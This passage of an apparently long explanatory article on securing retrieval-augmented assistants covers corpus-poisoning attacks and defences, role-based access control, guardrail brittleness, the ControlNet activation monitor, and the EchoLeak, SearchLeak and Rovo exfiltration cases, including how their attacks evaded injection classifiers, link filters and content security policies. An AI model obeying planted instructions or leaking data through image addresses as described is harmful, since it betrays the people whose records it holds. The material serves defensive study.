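| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, reranker known | 82.2% | 72.2% |

With no attack, the reranker also raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%, so an operator loses little by adding one. But some of the protection may come from a step before reranking, in which Yang and colleagues appended the user's question to every candidate. A planted text that already contained the question then no longer had an advantage. A hospital that installs a standard reranker without this step may see a smaller benefit.

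The last two rows show the researchers' own attack, designed to get past rerankers. The attacker has a language model write a paragraph that opens with the false answer, sounds like an encyclopedia, gives plausible supporting details and stays on topic. An attacker who also has the reranker's parameters then changes about five characters per text, on average, to raise its score. With only one planted document, this version still succeeded 58.6% of the time.

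The reranker reduced the new attack's success rate from 91.8% to 63.0% when the attacker did not know about the reranker. It is still a sensible part of the system, but the 3.0% in the top row reflects CorruptRAG's rigid template more than how safe the hospital would be. Rewriting that template as prose raised the rate to 27.2%.

### When false documents read like true ones

The main objection to document filters is that well-made poison looks like ordinary text. Xu and colleagues call this a "signal mismatch" because newer attacks use fluent text that suits the collection and is easy to retrieve, while many defences still look for text that stands out. *RAGuard* (2026) similarly criticises filters trained on labelled examples of poison, which fail when the style of attack changes. A filter's score therefore depends heavily on which poison its developers chose for the test.

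An attacker's notice of a dose change could match the pharmacy's own notice word for word, and then no analysis of the text could distinguish them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders rely instead on provenance, on how a document behaves across many questions, and on how much it influences the answer. Defenders can use provenance to tell the two notices apart if the pharmacy signs its documents and the attacker can't use the pharmacy's account. Provenance works best for a closed store with a few known contributors, and much less well for web pages by strangers. It is also less studied, since only four of the 56 defence papers in the survey focus mainly on protecting or repairing the store itself.

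*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that calculates which words in each retrieved passage most affect the model's tendency to begin an answer with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several passages, a second check tests whether they drive the answer. At a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

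Several genuine documents can also give the same answer because it is correct. On 17 sets of genuine passages that agreed closely, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Influence alone doesn't show whether matching passages are genuine or planted, and a single planted document produces no repetition for TRACE to detect.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on the generator's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, recorded while it produces correct and poisoned answers. On Natural Questions, the detector caught 98–99% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.6–1.9% of correct ones. The operator needs examples of poison for training and access to the model's internals, which most rented models don't provide. The test questions were about public facts, so the detector may partly have picked up conflicts between the planted text and what the model had learned in training.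 If so, it would do worse on a December revenue figure that was not in the model's training data.

### Letting the passages vote

Because screening may miss some poisoned passages, designers can also limit each passage's effect on the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This way, a planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

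Suppose a doctor asks for a dose and the system retrieves ten passages. Seven are genuine and support 5 mg, and three are planted and support 50 mg, so a vote among the passages selects the correct dose. If the system retrieves only five passages and the attacker has planted all of them, the vote selects 50 mg.

The outcome also depends on how many genuine passages contain the answer. If only two of the seven mention the dose and the other five lead the model to reply that it doesn't know, the attacker wins by three votes to two. Xiang and colleagues state that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person with only those passages couldn't give a reliable answer.

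When the condition holds by a wide enough margin, voting provides a guarantee. Let k be the number of passages retrieved and m the most that the attacker can plant among them. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top k − m genuine passages always remain. If a and b are the votes that these passages give to the leading answer and the runner-up, the leading answer is certain to win when

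a − b > m

If three of ten passages are planted, seven genuine votes remain. A six-to-one split among those seven is safe because the attacker can raise the runner-up only to four, but a five-to-two split lets the attacker force a tie at five. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "5 mg" and "the dose is 5 mg" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per passage, so repeating a keyword in a planted passage doesn't raise its count. It keeps the keywords that enough passages support and has the model write a final answer from those alone. Another version adds up the model's probabilities for the next word across passages, which works because no passage can contribute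 a probability above one.

Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the system provably gives the right answer whatever the attacker plants within the limit. With one planted passage in ten, the results for two small open models were:

| Questions | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
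| RealtimeQA, short answer | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Certified accuracy is a worst-case figure, so an attack may well fail even on a question that has no guarantee. When the researchers ran actual poisoning and injection attacks with one planted passage, no more than 15% succeeded. With five planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero, as the condition implies.

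Yang and colleagues' new attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 72.2% with only the reranker. RobustRAG's guarantee didn't apply because an average of about 4.2 of the five passages their system used per question were the attacker's, which didn't meet the guarantee's condition. TrustRAG reduced the same attack's success rate to 48.0%, which is better but still far from safe.

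For the hospital, voting suits questions that many independent documents answer, such as the standard dose of a common drug. It offers little protection for December's revenue if only one ledger contains the figure, since a single planted record would tie the vote. Voting also suits questions that one passage can answer alone. An accountant who wants the total of three departments' budgets may need three passages together, and no answer drawn from just one of them would contain the total. RobustRAG can group several passages together, which helps with accuracy, but a planted passage then affects everything in its group.

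The extra model calls slow the system down. Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.2 to 3.7 times. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the time per question rose from about two seconds to 15, and TrustRAG took ten. The operator could reserve such checks for questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also relies on a majority, but it treats passages that the search engine ranks higher as more reliable. It looks for the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other. If seven passages agree on 5 mg and three on 50 mg, it selects the seven. The method assumes that a consistent majority exists, which may not be true when the question is ambiguous or there is a genuine medical dispute.

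A ranking is a reasonable sign of reliability on the web, where search engines try to favour reputable sites. In the hospital's vector index, a high rank means only that a passage resembles the question, and the attacker writes his text to resemble it. Xiang and colleagues regard rankings and timestamps as too easy to manipulate. The hospital's provenance records are a better guide, and it could use them to give the pharmacy's formulary more weight than a vendor's report. Xu and colleagues mention a system, RA-RAG, that weights sources by credibility in this way. A trusted source could then outweigh several unknown ones, but a false document under the pharmacy's name would also do more damage.

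### Finding the document after a wrong answer

If a doctor notices that the assistant has given an impossible dose, someone has to find the document that caused it. RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), starts with the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the passages most relevant to the question and has a language model identify those responsible for the error. It then removes those passages and retrieves again, because lower-ranked passages move up and some of them may be poisoned too. It stops when no poisoned texts remain among the top results. Examining the whole store instead would take far longer and wrongly flag more genuine documents.

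When Chen and colleagues re-ran RAGForensics with three small models, it identified 85–99% of PoisonedRAG attacks and took 5–17 seconds per question. That is slow for checking every question but acceptable for an investigation.

The method depends on somebody noticing the wrong answer. An impossible drug dose will probably prompt a complaint, but a slightly wrong revenue figure may not, and nobody is likely to report answers that gradually come to favor one supplier. Tracing also covers only the question being investigated, so a poisoned document aimed at another question stays in the store.

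Once the hospital has identified one false report, it can use provenance records to find every other document from the same contributor and check them together. It should then ask the system the original question again, in case a deleted document still affects the answer.

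## Screening users' questions and enforcing their access rights

Even a genuine document may be one that a particular user shouldn't see. If a doctor asks the hospital's assistant for December's registration-fee revenue, the simplest way to protect the ledger is to exclude it from her search, because the model can't copy a passage it never received, however she words the question.

### Filtering the search by permission

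Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a small system of this kind, which Xu and colleagues list as AC-RAG. A permissions database links each document to the users or roles that may read it. The system retrieves passages as usual, looks each one up in the database, discards any the user may not read, and gives the model the rest.

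The test used 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4. Some users could read all of them and others only three. When a restricted user asked what symptoms Mark Lee and Lisa Nguyen had, the system described Mark Lee's and told the user to ask someone with full access about Lisa Nguyen. The researchers also found that answers to random questions respected the permissions, but they don't report how many questions they asked, and they tried no attacks. This is weak evidence for a finished product, though the main claim hardly needs a large experiment.

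The reply about Lisa Nguyen may reveal a little too much, because it suggests that the store holds a record on her. In a psychiatric clinic, that alone could be sensitive. A safer system would give the same reply about a patient whose record the user may not see as about someone who was never a patient.

Filtering after retrieval can also leave too few passages. Suppose an accountant asks about wages, and the top five passages include four personnel files he may not read. The filter leaves only one passage, even if payroll summaries that he may read ranked sixth and seventh. In *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, Chen and Taipalus (2026) therefore apply the filter during the search, so that the retriever ranks only permitted passages.

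In their system, each passage has a type, such as symptoms or treatment, and a database lists the types that each role may see. A language model reads the question and works out which types it concerns. The system then searches only within

permitted types ∩ types the question concerns

and falls back on the permitted types when the question asks for something outside them. The language model may misread a question or fall for a trick in it, but the worst result should be a poor search, because the permissions come from the database and the model can't add to them.

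Permissions based only on the type of information would be too coarse for the hospital, since a doctor whose role covers symptoms could read about every patient's symptoms. AC-RAG's permissions for individual documents could limit her to her own patients, so the hospital probably needs both kinds of permission.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality (2026)* describes other places to enforce permissions, including a separate index for each group of users and a gateway outside the vector database. Some recent schemes build the policy into the embeddings, for example by rotating each group's vectors differently. Suppose the system turns all the accountants' vectors by 90 degrees, both questions and documents. The revenue question from the first section moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and the December record from (8, 15) to (−15, 8), and their similarity is still 84/85, or 0.99. A doctor's question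 stays at (3, 4), so its similarity to the rotated record is

(3×(−15) + 4×8) / (5×17) = −13/85 ≈ −0.15

and the record drops down her results without any lookup of permissions. But a low score isn't a prohibition, because a retriever returns its top k passages even when all of them score badly. Rotation also preserves the angles among the accountants' own documents, so a thief who got hold of the vectors could still see which ones resemble each other. An explicit filter seems the better choice for most operators, not least because an auditor can check it.

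### What a permission filter leaves open

The filter depends on its labels, and a single label may not suit everything in a document. A ledger that belongs to the accountants may include scanner repairs, and a personnel file that logistics staff need for a name and department also contains a salary. An operator can label smaller passages, or remove the forbidden parts of a passage before the model reads it. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) take the second approach in *SD-RAG*, and argue that most existing methods overlook the risk of giving the model restricted text at all.

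Some systems also search a knowledge graph, a network of people and things linked by their relations. Thornton (2026) showed in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* that a permitted passage can lead to forbidden ones through these links. For example, logistics staff might retrieve a repair log that names a scanner. The scanner links to the ledger entry for its purchase, which links to the rest of the hospital's accounts. A system that checked permissions only for the repair log would pass the accounts to the model. An attacker doesn't have to plant anything, because departments naturally mention the same people and equipment. The remedy is to check the user's permissions again at every link.

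If an assistant runs its own searches through an account that can read everything in the file store, each search has to be limited to the files the person asking may read. Saved answers and the assistant's memory need the same limits, since an answer written for an accountant could otherwise turn up later in a doctor's conversation.

Mu and colleagues call access control the first line of defence but say that a single identity check before retrieval is not enough. They describe newer systems that also consider the question's intent and the sensitivity of the retrieved text, and check permissions again before the text reaches the model. These checks still wouldn't stop the vendor's hidden instruction if it sits in a repair report that logistics staff are allowed to read. They limit the damage, because the instruction can expose only what that user could already see, but it may still send that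 material to an outsider.

### Guardrails and the effect of retrieved text

Many operators also use a guardrail, a separate filter that classifies questions and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for programming rules about what a system may accept and output, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks documents and users' prompts for attacks.

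These tools can catch crude attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, but they weren't built to distinguish a doctor's question from an accountant's. Yao and colleagues made this criticism of guardrails when they proposed ControlNet, and it is fair of the default settings. NeMo Guardrails can apply role rules, but a developer has to write them.

A guardrail's verdict may also change when it receives retrieved passages along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful questions from seven existing collections. Three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models judged each question alone, then again with five Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

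The verdict changed for 10.9% of questions on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of questions. Roughly 22% of the harmful questions were rejected when it saw them alone but approved when encyclopedia text was added, while only about 2% went from approved to rejected. The added text therefore raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points.

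One passage caused much of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference. She et al. also tested 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Verdicts changed for about 14% of these, and most changes were corrections from unsafe to safe. Bland informational text apparently makes whatever accompanies it look safer, which helps both innocent users and attackers.

The researchers tried two remedies. When the larger GPT-oss model judged questions, giving it more time to reason reduced the changes by only about half a percentage point. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved text reduced the changes for three of the five guardrails, but a larger share of the remaining changes were errors for four of the five.

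The simplest response is to run a general guardrail on the user's question alone, before retrieval. A detector of hidden instructions, however, has to compare the retrieved passage with the question, as Rai's experiments with retrieved text showed. An operator therefore shouldn't send the same text to every filter. The study's harmful questions weren't attempts to read private records, so its percentages don't carry over to the hospital, but a team there could repeat the test on its own filter in an afternoon.

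### How ControlNet compares a question with past ones

ControlNet is meant to judge whether a question is normal for the person who asks it, so the same question can be harmless or forbidden depending on who asks. Yao and colleagues use a request for the hospital's 2024 revenue as an example of a harmless question in one part of their paper, and as an example of a forbidden question from a doctor in another.

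The operator first collects anchors for each role, which are legitimate questions and documents from the past. The language model processes them, and ControlNet records the activations inside it. Together, the anchors' activations mark out a zone of normal use for that role. When a new question arrives, ControlNet measures how far its activations lie from the anchors'. This is the activation shift index:

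ASI(q) = (1/n) × Σⱼ ‖f(q) − f(qⱼ)‖²

Here f(q) is the activation vector at a chosen layer when the model reads question q with the system prompt and retrieved passages, the qⱼ are the n anchors, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the accountants' anchors be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2):

| New question | Squared distance to (1, 0) | Squared distance to (0.8, 0.2) | ASI |
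|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ControlNet accepts the first question and rejects the second.

Yao and colleagues describe the index as a mean, but their printed equation omits the 1/n and so gives a sum. Anyone who builds the system should use the mean, because with 200 anchors spread in the same way, the sum for the normal first question would be 4, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

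The formula also has a weakness that the example hides. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their centre plus a constant for how widely they are spread:

ASI(q) = ‖f(q) − m‖² + V

In the example, the centre m is (0.9, 0.1) and the spread V is 0.02, so the second question scores 1.28 + 0.02 = 1.30, as before. The index therefore depends only on how far a question is from the average anchor. Suppose logistics staff normally ask about repairs, at (1, 0), and purchases, at (0, 1). Both questions have an index of 1. A question at (0.5, 0.5), which resembles neither, has an index of 0.5 and so appears more legitimate than the anchors. The more varied a job is, the more room there is for unrelated questions to score well. Using a separate group of anchors for each duty might help.

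ControlNet sorts questions by their index using a decision tree, a simple classifier, instead of a threshold set by hand. Such classifiers normally learn from labelled examples, so the operator would need both malicious and normal questions.

### Correcting the model's activations

ControlNet can also try to steer the model instead of refusing to answer. A small added network, ProNet, changes the activations at selected layers:

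h ← h + ε × c(x)

where h is the activation vector, c(x) is a correction that ProNet has learned for that role, and ε sets its strength. During training, ProNet reduces the sum of two quantities. One is the activation shift index, and the other is the usual language-modelling loss, which rises when the model predicts the correct text less well. The original model's parameters stay fixed.

If ProNet's correction for the rejected question at (0.1, 0.9) is (0.6, −0.6), then with ε = 1 the activations move to (0.7, 0.3) and the index falls from 1.30 to 0.10, well below the threshold. With ε = 0.5, they move to (0.4, 0.6) and the index falls to 0.52, just above the threshold.

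A lower index means that the model's internal state now resembles its state during normal questions, but the answer may not be safe. If the doctor's question brought the ledger into the prompt, the ledger remains there after the correction, and the model may still quote it.

### How well ControlNet worked

Yao and colleagues tested the detector with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral. They used MS MARCO, HotpotQA and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, for four kinds of attack. For unauthorised access, they used MedicalSys, their hospital dataset with four roles. The ranges below cover all models and datasets:

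| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | 0.950–0.985 | 95–99% |
| Extracting private data | 0.984–0.996 | 99–100% |
| Asking for another role's data | 0.909–0.915 | 67–72% |
| Knowledge poisoning | 0.915–0.997 | 86–100% |
| Hijacking the conversation through a document | 0.967–0.999 | 92–100% |

The mean AUROC was 0.974, but only three of the 39 results behind it concern access across roles, the problem that most distinguishes ControlNet from a guardrail. In those three, ControlNet made the wrong decision on 28–33% of questions. The paper's test against other defences used 2,000 malicious questions of each type and 5,000 harmless ones, a mix on which a filter that accepted every question would be right 71% of the time. The mix in the cross-role test isn't stated, so ControlNet's 67–72% accuracy there may or may not be better than accepting every question.

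The researchers attribute the classifier's errors to the similarity between different roles' material. This is surely part of the cause, since the hospital's departments write about the same staff and scanners. But an AUROC of 0.91 means that the index ranked the questions fairly well. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, and the test had equal numbers of each, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 83%. Some of the error therefore probably comes from the classifier's threshold. A threshold is easier to fix than a ranking, but an accuracy of 83% would still be poor for deciding who can read salaries.

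The MedicalSys dataset is useful but not very realistic. The researchers used a language model to anonymise the records, and the published samples show some damage. One describes a male patient with irregular periods, and a nurse's identity number implies that she was born 23 years later than her file states. Each role's sample also follows its own form, which probably makes the roles easier to separate than they would be in emails and meeting notes that mix several departments' business. The sample cross-role requests are also undisguised, such as a plain demand for another department's figures.

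ControlNet's AUROC was 0.978–0.985, compared with 0.872–0.897, 0.307–0.342 and 0.276–0.318 for three other defences. Only the first of the three is a detector. It gives the model a known instruction together with the suspect text and checks whether the model still follows that instruction. The other two change the prompt, one by repeating the user's task after the outside text and the other by warning the model about injected instructions. Neither is designed to score how suspicious a text is, so little can be concluded from their AUROCs, which are worse than chance. The tests didn't include a permission filter, which would have been the natural comparison for access across roles.

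The researchers also let an attacker replace five words in each question with synonyms. This made little difference for most attacks, but for private-data extraction AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in every experiment, from about 0.99 to below 0.9. The researchers suggest that the detector was sensitive to particular names in the attack prompts. For extraction of the system prompt, AUROC also fell from 0.99 at the model's first layer to 0.94 at the last. Early layers stay close to the words themselves, so the detector may be responding to vocabulary more than to intent. An informed attacker could do much more than swap synonyms. For example, IKEA's harmless-looking questions got past a detector based on ControlNet at a strict threshold.

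Yao and colleagues tested how ProNet's correction affects answers to ordinary questions, but did not report how often it stopped a leak or a poisoned answer. They compared answers with and without the correction using BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference answer. The combined score fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, although recall, which reflects how much of the reference the answer covers, fell by 0.08 and 0.09 on two of the three datasets. This is evidence that the correction does limited damage to normal answers, but not that it prevents harm. Until someone tests that, an operator should use the detector to refuse or flag questions and not rely on the correction.

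The researchers acknowledge that ControlNet filters by topic and can't filter single words, that its index is hard to interpret, and that it doesn't directly suit large networks of agents. Like RevPRAG, it also won't work with most rented models, and the operator would have to record the anchors again after changing the model. A new employee has no past questions to serve as anchors, and an employee who has been misusing the system for months may have supplied bad ones.

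ControlNet is best used as an additional detector behind a permission filter. It might detect an attempt to extract the system prompt, or an unusual passage that the user is allowed to read. A correct label in a database is far more reliable for preventing doctors from reading financial records.

### Other ways to make a model respect roles

Researchers are still looking for ways to apply roles without labelling every document. *ARBITER (2025)* uses NeMo Guardrails to check questions, retrieval and answers in turn. The system is quick to set up because the operator puts a few examples in the prompts instead of training a classifier. In a test with synthetic roles, it enforced access correctly 85% of the time. The 15% error rate might be tolerable for sorting internal newsletters, but not for medical records.

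*Role-Conditioned Refusals (2025)* compares stating the access rules in the prompt, running a separate access check alongside generation, and fine-tuning the model to refuse according to role. A separate check has an advantage in a retrieval system. If it never reads the retrieved documents, text hidden in them can't change its rules, whereas rules in the prompt are read together with any text an attacker has planted.

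*Permit (2026)* is closer to ControlNet because it enforces permissions through the model's internal representations during generation. It criticises older methods for needing separate modules or fixed policies whose overhead grows with the number of roles. ControlNet has this problem because each role needs its own anchors and correction. Four roles are manageable, but a large hospital may have hundreds of combinations of department, seniority and patient.

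### Monitoring a whole session

A user can also do harm without breaking any rule. For example, an accountant can subtract one permitted wage total from another to get one nurse's salary. Permission filters and ControlNet both check one question at a time, so they are unlikely to detect this. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2025)* measured theft from knowledge graphs using 50 to 250 questions and found that leakage rose with the number asked.

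The operator can cap the number of questions each user asks, but a cap is crude because it ignores what the questions are about. A doctor who asks 40 questions about one difficult patient is probably doing her job, but someone who spreads 40 questions over 40 patients she isn't treating may not be.

It may be better to count records. If Rᵢ is the set of records retrieved for a user's i-th question, the operator can track

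|R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ|

which is the number of different records she has reached so far. Suppose the hospital investigates anyone who reaches more than 200 in a week. A thief who stays under the limit would need 50 weeks to reach half of a store of 20,000. She can make her questions look as innocent as she likes, but she can't steal many records without reaching many records. With ten accounts she would need only five weeks, so the hospital should also compare accounts that behave alike. It would have to set the limit from its own staff's habits, and people such as auditors and new doctors would need higher ones.

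The log should include refused questions. After several refusals, the system could slow the account down or ask a person to review it. The log will contain patients' names and staff members' worries, so it needs access rules too.

None of this would catch the accountant's subtraction, which needs only two questions and perhaps two records. To catch it, the system has to work out what the answers reveal together. Only two of the 56 defence papers in Xu and colleagues' survey present defences designed for attacks spread over many questions. One of these defences, SEAL-Tag, keeps a table of the evidence about personal information behind each answer and combines the entries over a series of questions. In principle, such a system could detect that two answers, each harmless alone, together identify somebody.

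The other, DP-SynRAG, replaces the documents with an artificial collection that has similar content. It relies on differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. If a system protects each answer separately, the guarantee weakens with every question. A hundred answers with ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and so guarantees almost nothing. DP-SynRAG applies differential privacy only once, when it creates the artificial collection, so users can then ask any number of questions without weakening the guarantee.

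The artificial collection can't safely contain the exact details of any one patient. It might suit a researcher who wants to know how the hospital usually treats an illness. But a doctor who needs to know what dose her patient received this morning has to search the real records, which the hospital must still protect with permissions and monitored logs.

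## Controlling answers and other outgoing data

Even with permissions in place, the assistant may follow the vendor's hidden instruction and send him anything that the logistics clerk using it may read. The answer on the screen is only one way out:

| Way out | What carries the data | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The words | Read it |
| Link in an answer | The web address | Click |
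| Image in an answer | The image's web address | Nothing, because the browser loads it |
| Web search or page visit by the assistant | The search terms or the address | Nothing |
| Email or other tool call | The message or the tool's settings | Nothing, unless the system asks for approval |

A web address can carry data because a browser sends the address to the server when opening a page, and servers normally log such requests. If an attacker gets the assistant to add a patient's diagnosis to the end of an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the diagnosis in the server's log once a browser opens that address.

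Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The hospital's assistant needs private records to be useful, and it will always read some text from vendors and patients. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

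### EchoLeak and the controls that failed

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs, a security company's research group, reported to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that covered many subjects staff often ask about. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of them, Copilot retrieved part of the email and followed the attacker's instructions to put sensitive material from its prompt into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent that material to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

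The attack had to get past several Microsoft controls, the first of which was a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Aim Labs evaded it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. A stricter rule would keep mail from outside senders out of answers about internal matters unless the user asked for it. The instructions would not have reached the model, however harmless they looked, but employees would have to ask specifically for outside mail, such as a supplier's reply.

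Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. Software could instead convert the answer to the form the user will see and then delete every link to a site that isn't on an approved list. That would have stopped an earlier version of the attack, in which the employee had to click a link, and the image version too if the software also checked image addresses.

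Images let the attack work without a click. Blocking all web images in answers would have stopped that version, and the attacker would have needed someone to click a link.

The last control was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch addresses supplied by others. The browser could therefore reach the attacker's server through Teams. Microsoft could have removed such services from the list or made the Teams service refuse unknown destinations.

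In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) mapped defences to the steps of the attack. They ran no experiments, and they contradict themselves on one important defence, an internal-sources-only default. Their table marks it as failing to stop the automatic leak, but in the text they argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text seems right, since instructions the model never receives can't make it write an image address.

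Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and confirmed that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product had this flaw, but not that criminals exploited it.

### SearchLeak and the Rovo disclosures

About a year after that fix, the security company Varonis found a similar way to get data out of the same product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request, which Copilot treated as instructions to find an email and put its title into an image address.

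Copilot had a step that made such images harmless, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the request for the image. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. An operator can avoid the timing problem by cleaning each piece of an answer before displaying it, or by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, though holding it back makes users wait.

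Two disclosures from 2026 concern Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for searching a company's project tickets, documents and connected services such as Slack. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by PromptArmor, another security company, demonstrates an attack in which a user uploads a file with a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Following the instruction, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site and opens it. The attack worked even when the company using Rovo had switched off web search, because that setting did not disable the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

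The other attack, described in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), also began with a single click on a link that placed instructions in the assistant's chat. Rovo's research agent could read internal material and browse outside websites in the same run, so it could also send that material out. Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the audit trail would have resembled ordinary research, so a later log review might not have revealed the theft.

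Aim, Varonis and PromptArmor all sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft and Atlassian did fix the flaws behind EchoLeak, SearchLeak and RovoBlast.

In SearchLeak and RovoBlast, the attacker's words were submitted as the user's own question. This defeats any control that checks whether an action matches what the user requested. An assistant that accepts questions through links should show the question and wait for the user to press send.

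### Screening and redacting answers

Rules about links don't help when the answer itself gives information to a reader who shouldn't have it, such as when a doctor gets the assistant to reveal a nurse's salary. ControlNet acts before the model writes anything, so screening finished answers requires a separate component.

The simplest filter searches answers for patterns such as phone numbers and names. It may remove "Washington" when it means the state, because it is also a surname, and miss a patient who isn't named but can be identified by his age, postcode and doctor. *SEAL-Tag* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2026) aims to solve both problems. The model drafts an answer, then fills in a table listing the draft's sensitive details, the passages they came from, and whether the details together could identify somebody. A separate program called a probabilistic circuit uses the table to calculate the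 probability that the draft is unsafe. The system then shows the draft, masks part of it or refuses to answer.

A very simple circuit shows the calculation. Suppose 10% of drafts are unsafe. A birth date appears in 60% of unsafe drafts and 5% of safe ones, and an identifying combination of details appears in 50% of unsafe drafts and 10% of safe ones. If a draft contains both, and the two signs are independent within each group, the probability that it is unsafe is

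(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.87

| Entries in the table | Probability unsafe | Action, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | Show the draft |
| Birth date only | 0.43 | Mask the date |
| Birth date and identifying combination | 0.87 | Refuse |

Xie and colleagues constrain their circuit so that an additional sign of risk can never lower the score, which prevents an attacker from diluting a leak with harmless text. But this guarantee applies only to what is in the table. If the model filling in the table leaves out the birth date and the combination, the circuit returns 0.03 and the system shows the draft. That model has also read the user's question and the retrieved passages, either of which could contain an instruction to leave things out. The table has fields for contradictions and suspected attacks, but the same model fills those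 in.

Xie and colleagues report that SEAL-Tag reduced leakage more than eightfold under attacks that adapt to the system's replies. They generated the 40,000 training examples and the 12,000 test examples with the same procedure, but with different names and details, so SEAL-Tag may do worse on a hospital's real records. It also requires extra training of the model, so it can't be used with most rented models.

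SEAL-Tag is meant to resist attacks spread over many questions, but Xie and colleagues' score depends on the table for the current draft. When an accountant asks for December's wage total, November's total affects the score only if it is still in the prompt or the operator has added a record of past answers. Operators could sensibly base such a record on SEAL-Tag's table, but they shouldn't assume it would catch the accountant subtracting one total from the other.

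SD-RAG removes forbidden details from the passages before the model answers. The operator writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients", and the system attaches each rule to the passages most similar to it. After retrieval, a language model edits the passages according to their rules without seeing the user's question. The model then answers from the edited text in a separate call. Al Masoud and colleagues base this design on the principle that if an untrusted person will see a prompt's output, the prompt shouldn't contain both unfiltered private data and that person's unfiltered words.

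They compared SD-RAG with a single prompt containing the rules, the passages and the question. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys:

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, question with injection | Completeness, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| SD-RAG, rewording passages | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SD-RAG, cutting out details | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

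The comparison used 20 synthetic articles, two small models and one hand-written injection, so the exact scores may not carry over. The difference under attack is still large because the user's command can't restore details that the answering model never received. Even without an attack, the better version scored 0.83, which means it broke about one rule in six. To protect salaries, the hospital would do better to exclude the whole file.

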